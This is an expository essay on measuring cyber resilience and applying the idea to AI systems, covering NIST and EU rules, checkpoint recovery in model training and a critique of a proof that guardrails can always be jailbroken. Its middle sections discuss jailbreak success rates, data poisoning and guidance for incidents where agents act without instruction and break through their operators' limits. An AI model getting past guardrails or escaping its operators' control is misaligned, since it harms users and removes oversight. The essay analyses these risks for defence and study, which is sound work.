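Let Q(t) be a system's performance at time t, as a percentage of normal. For a hospital's booking service, Q could be the number of bookings it takes in an hour divided by the usual number. Suppose that a disruption starts at time t₀ and that performance is back to normal at t₁. The curve then gives three quantities:

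- Depth of loss is 100 − Q at the lowest point.
- Recovery time is t₁ − t₀.
- Lost performance is the area between normal and actual performance, L = ∫(100 − Q(t)) dt from t₀ to t₁.

Bruneau and colleagues proposed the area measure in 2003, in a study of how communities cope with earthquakes. Engineers often call the area the resilience triangle, because performance that drops suddenly and then recovers steadily leaves a triangular gap.

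This curve doesn't show the recovery point, which is how far back the restored state lies. If an attack destroys the booking data at 9:00, the last usable backup is from 8:20 and the service returns at 11:00, the recovery time is two hours and the recovery point is 40 minutes. Q can be back at 100% while 40 minutes of bookings are still missing. If intruders had been altering records for three days before anyone noticed, the last clean backup might be three days old, however often the hospital makes backups.

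Suppose two systems each suffer one disruption in 24 hours. System A runs at 60% for 10 hours, and system B stops completely for 3 hours. One percent-hour is the loss of 1% of normal performance for one hour. If L is the total loss in percent-hours, average performance over the day, as a percentage of normal, is 100 − L/24.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 40% | 100% |
| Recovery time | 10 hours | 3 hours |
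| Lost performance | 400 percent-hours | 300 percent-hours |
| Average over 24 hours | 83.3% | 87.5% |

System B has the better average, but it would fail a requirement to stay above 50%, and System A would fail a requirement to recover within four hours. An ambulance dispatcher would probably prefer A, because some calls always get through, while a payroll office might prefer B. Which system is more resilient depends on what its users can tolerate, so it can't be judged from one number. The averages also depend on the period measured. Over a week, the same disruptions give 97.6% for A and 98.2% for B, so both systems look good and the difference looks trivial.

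A different formula can reverse the ranking. *ResBench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a test for databases, uses eight scores instead of one. Its throughput score divides the work a database did during the disruption by the work it would normally have done in that time. This formula gives A 60 points and B none because it leaves out how long the disruption lasted, which a separate score measures.

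The adaptability score measures how much a database's results vary over repeated tests, whether they rise or fall. A database whose results go from 60 to 70 to 80 therefore gets the same score as one whose results go from 80 to 70 to 60. Of the eight scores, only deviation shows which database improved.

*6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, calls measurement "a largely unsolved problem" and gives an example of two recoveries that follow different curves but get the same score. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) adds that the longest or deepest stage of a disruption dominates the area, so a short but important stage can barely affect the total. It seems safest to publish the whole curve, or at least the depth, duration and area together.

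### Scoring by experts

Many organizations don't have a curve, because nothing serious has happened to them yet or because the system hasn't been built, but they can ask experts instead. The best-known method for doing this is the resilience matrix, which Linkov and colleagues published in 2013. *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems* (Collier, Panwar and colleagues, 2015) describes it in detail.

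The columns of the matrix are the stages of an incident, and the rows are four domains: equipment, information, how people make decisions, and how they organize and communicate. For each of the 16 cells, experts ask how the system handles that stage in that domain. Linkov and colleagues filled the cells with 49 metrics. The table gives a shortened example for each cell.

| Domain | Plan and prepare | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
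|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Put controls and sensors on critical equipment | Use spare equipment to continue service | Repair faulty controls and sensors | Review how the equipment was set up |
| Information | Plan how to store and contain sensitive data | Get relevant data to the people who decide | Compare systems before and after the event | Record how long discovery and recovery took |
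| Cognitive | Understand trade-offs between goals | Concentrate on critical services | Have rules for choosing between recovery options | Review how managers responded |
| Social | Make staff aware of cyber risks | Find and contact the right experts | Determine the organization's liability | Evaluate how employees responded |

The matrix requires few resources to use, and it covers things that performance curves don't record, such as whether anyone knows which expert to call. The Irish health service had no list of its most important clinical systems, and using the matrix before the attack would have shown this gap in the "plan and prepare" column.

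Its main weakness, as Collier and colleagues accept, is that it doesn't capture how performance changes over time. Most entries describe what an organization does, not how well that works. For example, a hospital can meet the entry about recording times by writing down that recovery took three weeks. Averaging the scores can also hide a failure to recover. A hospital that scores 8 out of 10 for preparing, absorbing and adapting but 0 for recovering has the same average as one that scores 6 throughout, although the first might never get its computers working again.

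*Cyber Resiliency Metrics Catalog*, by Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, lists nearly 500 metrics for "cyber resiliency" in the NIST and MITRE framework.

### The argument for experiments

In *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, Kott and Linkov (2021) argue that expert scores are not measurements. Linkov also led the work on the matrix. They reserve the word "measurement" for quantifying something objectively and empirically on a real or representative system, though they don't reject checklists, simulations or red teams (specialists who play the attacker).

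Their main reason is that adding defenses can make a system less resilient. A new control gives attackers another target and may interfere with existing controls. An automatic response may disable critical software or corrupt data. They argue that the only way to find out whether a control improves resilience is to measure the system's recovery with and without it.

*COHORT* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for individual network defenses. It replays an attack on an emulated network before and after a change and measures the drop in the share of attack steps that succeed. The result is sometimes negative, meaning the change helped the attacker.

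Kott and Linkov base their method on materials testing, where engineers bend a metal sample repeatedly until it breaks. For a computer system, testers would choose a representative task, apply attacks of different strengths and record how much of the task gets done. Kott and Linkov suggest four checks on the method. Repeating a test should give about the same result, and so should testing on a similar task. Much stronger defenses should raise the score, and much stronger attacks should lower it. If a result fails one of these checks, testers should look for an explanation and, if they find none, doubt the method.

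The analogy is weakest when it comes to the attack. An engineer can double the load on a beam, but nobody knows what it means to double a cyberattack. Kott and Linkov accept that this needs research and don't offer a finished method. They also go too far when they write that we can't reliably improve what we can't measure. A hospital that moves its only backup off the main network has improved its chances of recovering from an attack without measuring anything. Their argument is stronger for changes that have both benefits and drawbacks, such as rebuilding servers every night.

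### A military vehicle with a stuck fan

Kott and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory later built a test bed for such experiments. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how real electronic controllers from a Toyota security kit exchange messages with a military vehicle simulated in a video-game engine. An automated driver takes the vehicle around a 151-kilometer course of roads, hills and rough ground.

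In their case study, malware stops the fan controller from switching off the engine's cooling fan. The fan draws about 50 horsepower, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. The researchers simulated this effect without using real malware. Defensive software on the vehicle monitors the engine temperature, waits to confirm that any abnormality persists, and then reinstalls the fan controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds.

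Each run lasted 800 seconds, and the researchers compared fuel efficiency with a run in which there was no attack.

| | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Effect on fuel efficiency appears | 307 s | 669 s |
| Recovery begins, according to the fitted model | 408 s | 774 s |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the curves differed | 10.76% | 11.42% |

The two losses are close, as expected if the method is repeatable, but two attacks are a very small sample. The baseline was also a run without an attack rather than a run without defenses, so the figures measure how much performance was lost to the attack but not how much loss the defenses prevented. Fuel efficiency was the only measure of performance, yet a vehicle that has to deliver medicine by noon may succeed completely despite an 11% loss.

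The area under the curve doesn't separate a weak attack from a good defense. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, try to separate them with a simple equation. Let F be performance as a fraction of normal, M the strength of the malware and B the strength of everything that resists it:

dF/dt = B(1 − F) − MF

The defenses continuously restore a share of the lost performance at rate B, while the malware removes a share of the remaining performance at rate M. If both rates stay constant, performance settles at B/(M + B) of its normal level, so defenses three times as strong as the malware hold the system at 75%.

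For the vehicle, the fitted value of B after recovery began was 0.048 per second in one run and 0.046 in the other. Once the malware is gone, the remaining gap halves every ln 2/B seconds, or about 14 to 15 seconds. Ellis and colleagues first smoothed the fuel data with a 72-second moving average, so part of the apparent recovery time may come from the smoothing.

The equation can also fit the data well with the wrong parameter values. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, generated artificial data from known values and then tried to recover those values from the data. Their fitted curve followed the general trend well, but the estimated rate at which the malware weakened was about 77 times the true rate. A performance curve may therefore not show whether the defense and the attack were both strong or both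 weak.

Measuring resilience through experiments also requires expert judgment. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023), a fuller account of the project, uses a weighted average to combine several objectives into one score, and experts have to choose the weights.

### Breaking things on purpose

Companies that run large online services test resilience more directly, by deliberately causing failures and watching what happens. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces this practice, called chaos engineering, to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's live systems. Current tools can crash a program, slow down a network or use up a machine's memory. *Resilient Microservices* (2025) recommends starting with faults that can affect only a small part of the service, and having a way to undo them.

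The largest recent experiment of this kind tested Kubernetes, a widely used program that runs other programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. *Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection* (2025) reports 11,965 fault scenarios on systems that ran either entirely in a data center or partly on machines closer to the users. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, the mixed systems' responses were about 80% more stable when the network was slow or split, but the data-center systems were about 47% more resilient when bandwidth was short. Which design is more resilient therefore depends on the fault, so a buyer would have to know which fault is more likely.

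The choice of faults also affects how much a test finds. In one study in the same survey, a method that selected faults carefully uncovered 86% of the ways a service could miss its performance targets, compared with 48% for random faults. Of the survey's 20 resilience-testing studies with an identifiable setting, 19 were done in laboratories. The other found 237 vulnerabilities in three months across 512 small services in industrial use.

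Recovering from an attack differs from recovering from a crash because the attacker tries again. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) tests software from the Dutch research organization TNO on a deliberately vulnerable web application. A small monitoring program runs beside the application. If it detects a break-in followed by malicious code running, it makes Kubernetes replace the application with a clean copy.

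The researchers ran two kinds of attack ten times each, with two rounds of attack and repair in every run. Every attack succeeded, and the software detected and removed every one. Detection took an average of 3.2 seconds for one kind and 3.8 for the other, and replacement took another 9.1 and 9.6 seconds. These are good results, but if the runs were independent, 20 runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

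Gijsen and colleagues then used a mathematical model to calculate how often the software must check for attacks when four copies of the application share the work. They required that, on average, at least 75% of the copies be running and uninfected. The software had to check about every 3 seconds against the fastest attacker they considered, and every 18 seconds against a slower one. Because the 75% is an average, all four copies could still be down at once for a while.

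Repeating the attacks revealed two problems that a test with a single attack would have missed. After detecting an attack, the monitoring program ignored the same technique for 60 seconds, a setting meant to prevent overreaction. After five replacements, Kubernetes began to delay further ones because it treats a program that keeps restarting as faulty. The application also kept its original flaw, so the attacks and repairs could have gone on indefinitely.

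Unlike these experiments, a recovery exercise includes the people who do much of the work in a real recovery. Our hospital could restore its booking system onto clean computers and time the recovery from the start of the outage until a clerk has made a correct urgent booking. Stopping when the files are back would be too early, because staff may still lack passwords or a working network. The hospital can also find the recovery point by checking which bookings are missing.

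One exercise isn't enough to measure resilience. Suppose that five rehearsals take 20, 22, 25, 28 and 95 minutes and the target is 30. The hospital met the target four times out of five, but the slowest rehearsal raises the average to 38 minutes, which makes the hospital look too slow in general. That rehearsal is worth investigating separately, because it may have had a specific cause, such as the only person who knew a password being on vacation.

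### What a good score can miss

The choice of Q can make a broken system look well defended. If Q counts only failed attacks, a security patch that crashes the whole service gets a perfect score. *RvB* (2026), which tests automatic software repairs, calls this "fake defense success" and counts it separately from repairs that leave the service working. Measuring only the work done can instead hide an attack. Attackers spent eight weeks inside the Irish health service's network before encrypting anything, and during that time a curve of appointments or X-rays would probably have stayed close to 100%. Stolen records don't lower such a curve either. A hospital therefore needs separate measures for intrusions and stolen records, such as how long an intruder remains undetected, though it can know this only for the intruders it eventually finds.

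Adaptation is hard to measure because attacks differ. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) examines data from an industrial control system during 14 attack periods. The system's deviation from its usual state tended to shrink from one period to the next, as it would if the system, or the people running it, were learning. But the data don't include the types of attack, so the later attacks may have been milder.

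A benchmark can also reward something other than what its users think. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network that researchers use to compare programs that learn to defend it. The programs lose points for damage and disruption. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that they also lose a point each time they order the simulator to restore a computer, even if the simulator then discards the order. The challenge's published scoring tables don't list this penalty, yet it accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between the two leading programs with public code. Two identical copies of one program could differ by as much as 14.9 points by chance, while the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard was 4.65.

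The same audit shows that a program's score against one attacker can be a poor predictor of how it will perform against another. When Rice and colleagues replaced the standard attacker with one that concentrated on doing damage, both programs lost about six times as many points. The two attackers used the same basic actions, but in different proportions. A real attacker may also use methods that nobody has thought to include in a test.

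People also tend to prepare for a test they know in advance. A hospital that always rehearses the loss of the same server on a Tuesday morning will get faster at restoring it in those conditions, but may not get better at handling other failures. Testers can keep the scenario secret and change it each time, but then a better result may only mean that the scenario was easier. One compromise is to repeat a fixed exercise to track progress and add a surprise one to see whether the progress carries over to unfamiliar scenarios.

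## What does resilience mean for an AI system?

An AI system is resilient if it can keep doing its essential work safely when something damages or deceives the model, and if people can restore the model afterwards. Noticing the damage is often the hardest part, because a damaged model usually keeps producing answers. NIST now advises developers to prepare for some attacks to succeed as well as try to block them, but its draft guidance on recovery still has gaps.

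### The definition in NIST's AI framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, calls an AI system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use. The framework also calls a system resilient if it can maintain its "functions and structure" through internal and external change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

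Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a model that sorts chest X-rays into those that probably show pneumonia and those that probably don't. To apply the first condition, the hospital would ask whether the classifier still works when a new scanner produces darker images, or when doctors start using it on children. To apply the second, it would also ask what happens when the classifier can't sort an image reliably. The classifier degrades safely if it passes doubtful images to a radiologist, but not if it labels every image even when the label is little better than a guess.

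NIST's general glossary lets a degraded system count as resilient if its essential capabilities continue. The AI framework's added requirement of *safe* degradation is useful, because a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis. But the framework's two conditions are alternatives, so a system that meets the first doesn't have to degrade safely. The first condition also covers only what is "unexpected", so, read literally, it excludes withstanding prompt injection, which anyone who runs a chatbot now expects. NIST probably didn't intend this, since the same passage extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use".

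The definition also covers "the ecosystems in which they are deployed". For the classifier, these include the scanners, the software that delivers the images and the radiologists. The service can be resilient even with a fragile classifier if the radiologists have the time and skill to read every image themselves. A hospital that has let its radiologists go lacks this fallback, so its service can be fragile even if the classifier is very reliable. The OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, also looks beyond the model. Its framework for examining how US banks use AI lists operational resilience, cybersecurity and supplier risks as separate components.

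Neither condition mentions recovery, but the same passage also describes resilience as a return to normal function, and a system can meet either description without meeting the other. If an attack disables the classifier for a day and staff then restore it fully, it has returned to normal but did not withstand the attack. If its accuracy drops permanently and it passes the harder images to radiologists, it may have degraded safely, but it hasn't returned to normal. Holling drew a similar distinction between ecological and engineering resilience, but NIST uses one word for both ideas. A hospital buying a classifier should therefore specify how many errors it will accept during a disruption and how soon it wants normal accuracy back.

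NIST adapted its definition of resilience from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness terms, so anyone quoting NIST's wording should cite NIST rather than ISO. NIST credits the same document for its definition of robustness but does not mark that definition as adapted.

*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes NIST's separate AI glossary. NIST released the glossary as a beta spreadsheet and plans a final version, so it isn't a firm basis for a contract yet. NIST's AI framework is provisional too. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. None of these topics affects the definition of resilience, so it may well stay the same.

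### Robustness and resilience in one classifier

Robustness is the ability to keep the same level of performance under varied conditions. Suppose the hospital is comparing two classifiers that each read 500 X-rays a day with 94% accuracy, or 30 errors a day. A scanner update then changes the images slightly. Classifier A's accuracy falls to 92%, and nobody corrects it. Classifier B's falls to 70%, but staff notice and restore it to 94% after two days.

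| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy just after the update | 92% | 70% |
| Accuracy from the third day | 92% | 94% |
| Extra errors in the first two days | 20 | 240 |
| Extra errors in the first 30 days | 300 | 240 |

A is more robust, while B is more resilient in the sense of returning to normal. After 24 days they have made the same number of extra errors, and from then on A has made more. B could still be the more dangerous choice, because it made all its extra errors in two days and a radiologist who trusted it could have missed many sick patients.

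Safe degradation would have helped B. If an automatic check had sent every image after the first 50 to a radiologist, B would have made only about 12 extra errors. The hospital would have needed enough radiologists to read the other 950 images from those two days.

The two properties overlap in NIST's framework, which says a robust system should also minimize harm to people in unexpected settings. This is close to degrading safely. The framework also says that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The hospital might have to accept slightly lower accuracy on ordinary days to get a classifier that works better with a new scanner.

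Attacks are a harder test than scanner updates because attackers search for inputs on which the model fails. A classifier can be 92% accurate on altered images overall and still misclassify every image an attacker chooses.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients or screens job applicants. It uses "resilient" for two duties. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. They must also be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, output or performance.

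The duty about errors and faults resembles fault tolerance. The Act suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but allows other means. The duty to protect against outsiders is mostly a security requirement. Where appropriate, companies must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning. Article 15 comes closest to requiring recovery with the word "resolve", but it sets no recovery time and doesn't require a system to regain its earlier accuracy.

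Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Otherwise, a damaged model could learn from its own mistakes and get steadily worse.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that on July 24, 2026, the EU published a law postponing them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write standards explaining how companies can comply. Nobody has yet settled how a company could show that its system is "as resilient as possible".

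### Why AI failures are different

In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from NIST, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) find that AI's behavior and flaws tend to depend more on context than those of other computer systems, and to be harder to predict, diagnose and document.

A damaged model can give wrong answers without any outage. The Irish health service noticed a ransomware attack when its computers stopped working, but a classifier that has begun to miss pneumonia still answers within a second. A hospital using it would find the problem only by checking its answers against another source, such as patients' later diagnoses, and by then the disruption could have lasted for weeks.

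Correct behavior is also hard to define exactly. A payroll program is correct if it pays people what their contracts specify. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which patterns of light and dark mean pneumonia, so the hospital uses a model that learned from examples. Testers have to rely on a sample of images with known diagnoses. With 500 images, a measured accuracy of 94% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. A restored classifier could therefore be slightly worse than the original and still pass the test.

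Poisoning also leaves no single damaged place to repair. If an attacker changes a patient's address in a database, staff can find and correct the record. A poisoned training example slightly changes many of the model's weights, and so does every honest example. Staff can load an older copy of the model, but this helps only if the copy predates the poisoning.

Programmers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but developers usually can't fix a model's flaws this way. Further training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and a filter in front of the model leaves the flaw inside it. Megas and colleagues point out that some flaws are inherent in the model or its training data.

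These are differences of degree, since large programs rarely have complete specifications either, and databases can also suffer silent damage. Models are easier to restore in one respect, because a sound copy of the weights contains everything the model has learned and staff can load it quickly. Much of an AI system is also ordinary software. NIST's *AI Research* notes that some of AI systems' security risks are the same as those of any other software, but that existing frameworks can't comprehensively address attacks on machine learning.

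### The four goals applied to an AI system

The four goals of the NIST and MITRE framework apply to the X-ray classifier without much strain. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Goal | What the hospital can do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Record which data trained the classifier, test it on altered images, and keep radiologists in practice | Nobody can list every input that might mislead it |
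| Withstand | Send doubtful images to a radiologist, and have people check a sample of the rest | The classifier may be confident and wrong |
| Recover | Load an earlier version and test it before using it on patients | The earlier version may contain the same damage or be out of date |
| Adapt | Retrain the classifier on the kinds of image it got wrong, and improve the checks | Retraining may make other answers worse |

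Passing doubtful images to a radiologist depends on the classifier flagging them, which a damaged classifier may fail to do. Checking a random sample avoids this weakness. If radiologists check 5% of the images, or 25 a day, they will normally find one or two errors a day. After classifier B's drop to 70% accuracy, they would find seven or eight and would probably notice on the first day. After classifier A's drop to 92%, they would find an average of two a day instead of 1.5, and it could take them more than a month to be sure that anything had changed.

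### Could prevention be enough?

Recovery matters much more if developers cannot block every harmful input, and NIST says a mathematical proof shows that they cannot. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in a security journal in May 2026, and NIST announced it on June 9.

The proof concerns guardrails, which are the rules, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from following forbidden requests. Getting past them is called jailbreaking. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) builds on a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs.

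Vassilev assumes that a policy determines which prompts are forbidden, and that everything an AI system does is computation. He also assumes a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument then has five steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is also forbidden.
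2. Choose a number n and consider this statement about a prompt x: "Every program that outputs x is more than n bits long." Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
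4. This program can be much shorter than n bits, because writing down the number n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits, the total is 50,020.
5. Suppose the program outputs a prompt. The checker has then accepted that no program of a million bits or fewer can output this prompt, yet a program of 50,020 bits has just done so. Since the checker never accepts a false statement, the program can't output anything. The checker therefore can't confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

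Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy. He recommends that organizations have specialists constantly look for new jailbreaks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that the industry has already moved toward continuous testing and that prompt injection became a recurring problem in live systems during 2025.

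This is sensible advice, but the theorem supports it less firmly than NIST's announcement suggests. The checker can't confirm a certain statement about the length of programs, but a guardrail only has to judge whether a prompt is harmful. Step 3 even assumes that a program can go through the forbidden prompts, so it must have some way to recognize them. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no harmful prompt would get past it. Vassilev would need a further argument to show that every *useful* guardrail lets some harmful prompts through.

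Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case, but his proof has a gap. In one of the two possibilities he considers, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so a checker that fails to prove it hasn't missed anything. He makes a stronger practical point, that there are far too many possible prompts for any organization to test them all.

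His examples of ambiguous language are also more convincing than the theorem about program length, and they don't depend on it. A historian, a cryptography student and a thief could all ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If they use the same words, a guardrail whose only input is those words has to treat all three alike, and will be wrong about at least one of them.

The proof also doesn't show how many harmful prompts get through, how hard they are to find or how much damage they do. Answering those questions takes experiments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), which Vassilev cites, describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about 3%, but Vassilev describes the success rate as nearly perfect because attackers who kept trying almost always got through.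 If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Real attackers also learn from their failures. These figures are for 2025 models and don't describe current ones.

The best evidence for prevention comes from defenses with a narrow aim. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained to recognize requests about a short list of dangerous subjects. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but four participants in a later public challenge still got past all eight levels.

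Making attacks rarer may be enough for some purposes. Vassilev's goal is to make jailbreaks cost more than attackers can afford. Suppose finding a prompt that works costs $5,000, and each use earns the attacker $100. If defenders notice and block the prompt after 200 uses, the attacker makes $15,000. If they do so after 30 uses, the attacker loses $2,000. Faster monitoring and repair can therefore discourage attacks as well as limit the damage. This reasoning works less well against attackers who want to cause harm and don't care about profit, or when a prompt earns more because it works on several companies' systems.

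Developers can prevent some kinds of harm more reliably by limiting which systems a model can access. If the X-ray classifier has no connection to the hospital's prescription system, no image can make it change a prescription.

### How far NIST's drafts cover recovery

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists 106 outcomes that an organization should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Megas and colleagues rate each outcome as a high, moderate or "foundational" priority, with separate ratings for securing AI systems, using AI in defense and resisting attackers who use AI.

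Megas and colleagues rate none of the eight recovery outcomes as a high priority for securing AI systems. They rate two as moderate and six as foundational, but stress that foundational does not mean low and that the ratings are subjective. They give high priority to two outcomes under "respond" that recovery depends on: finding the root cause of an incident, and preserving data about it, such as which version of a dataset trained the model. For example, a hospital that doesn't know when its classifier was damaged can't tell which older copy is safe.

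The draft describes recoveries of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, staff restore data from a backup or update the software. In harder ones, they return to an older version of the system, and in the hardest they may have to retrain the model completely. Megas and colleagues also recommend testing old models regularly, because a stored model can become less accurate even if it hasn't changed. For example, a copy from before the hospital replaced its scanners may do badly on the new images.

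Some of the best advice on recovery is easy to miss because it appears only in the column about using AI in cyber defense. The draft advises organizations to decide in advance what would make them roll back a model, to check a restored model for leftover poisoning, and to confirm its accuracy before declaring that operations are back to normal. A classifier that reads X-rays needs these checks as much as one that detects malware, but in the column about securing AI systems, the entry on checking restored systems reads only "Standard cybersecurity practices apply."

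NIST published a draft of the Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and warned that it could change significantly. In August 2026, NIST published Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), which collects feedback for the next draft. The themes in its abstract include governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems and the need for consistent terms, but not recovery.

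The control overlays should eventually be more specific. Each overlay adapts NIST's catalog of security controls to one kind of AI system or user. NIST proposes five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In October 2026, the project's page listed a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which includes the X-ray classifier. The overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and when a classifier gives wrong answers on time, that is a failure of integrity. The catalog also contains controls for contingency planning and recovery, so the finished overlays could cover those as well.

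On November 9, NIST published its newest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks on machine learning and the defenses against them. It updates an earlier series of reports and goes beyond prevention to cover methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a new index for them. The draft is meant to establish a common language for later standards and practical guides, so it isn't a recovery manual. The public can comment until December 18.

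Government agencies have also published advice for incidents in which nobody attacks the AI system. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers incidents in which agents take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and break through their operator's limits. One of its ten voluntary practices concerns recovery and advises organizations to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. An agent in such an incident may be working well technically. Recovery then means restoring people's control over it, and restarting it too soon could make matters worse.

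More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed gaps in how organizations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and explore new resources for model developers. It also wants to clarify who is responsible for what when one company develops a model, another builds a service on it and a third uses the service. A hospital that buys its classifier from a supplier needs to know this before an incident, because it may not have the training data or expertise to repair the model.

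## How can a machine-learning model withstand damage and recover from it?

Developers recover well from hardware failures during training because they usually notice a failure at once and have a recent copy of the model. Damage from poisoned training data is much harder to repair. It can go unnoticed for weeks, and the main shortcut, removing the bad data's influence without retraining, doesn't yet work reliably.

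### Hardware failures during training

Developers train large language models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In most large runs, each GPU processes some of the data, then all the GPUs combine their results and update the model's weights together, so one failed GPU can stop the whole run.

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints so that they don't have to start again after a failure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and whatever else training needs to resume, such as its position in the data. When a machine fails, they replace it, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the training done since it was saved.

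When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on effective training, because it had automated most of the recovery.

Several developers have since published similar figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month training run at the Chinese technology company. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) covers a run spread over several data centers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. The most recent report is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about the company's first open-weight model.

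| Run | Chips | Share of time on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Google (*Gemini 2.5*) | Several groups of 8,960 | 93.4% |
| Meta, a recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Beam, first training stage (Reflection AI) | 6,144 | 77.0% |

These percentages aren't all measured the same way. Google's is the share of time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks. Excluding those lowers the figure to about 89%. Reflection AI counts only steps that contributed to the final model, and it used the machines for something else for 1.7 of the run's 21.9 days. Excluding those days raises its figure from 77% to about 83%.

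Beam's run also improved after Reflection AI restarted it for the last fifth of the steps with several fixes, including better hardware checks and a different checkpoint frequency. Useful time rose to 92.3%, but that figure covers only 3.4 days, and because the company made the changes together, it is unclear which helped most.

The 77% figure leaves out some of the effects of a failure. Training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes, but took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had fully regained its speed. Automatic recovery resolved 89 of the 99 failures recorded in a later stage of Beam's training, so people are still needed.

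### How often to save, and what happens at larger scale

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a crash, but saving can itself interrupt training. Suppose that each save stops training for c minutes, that developers save every T minutes, and that failures come every M minutes on average. A failure at a random moment loses about T/2 minutes of work, so the share of time lost to saving and repeating is roughly

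c/T + T/(2M)
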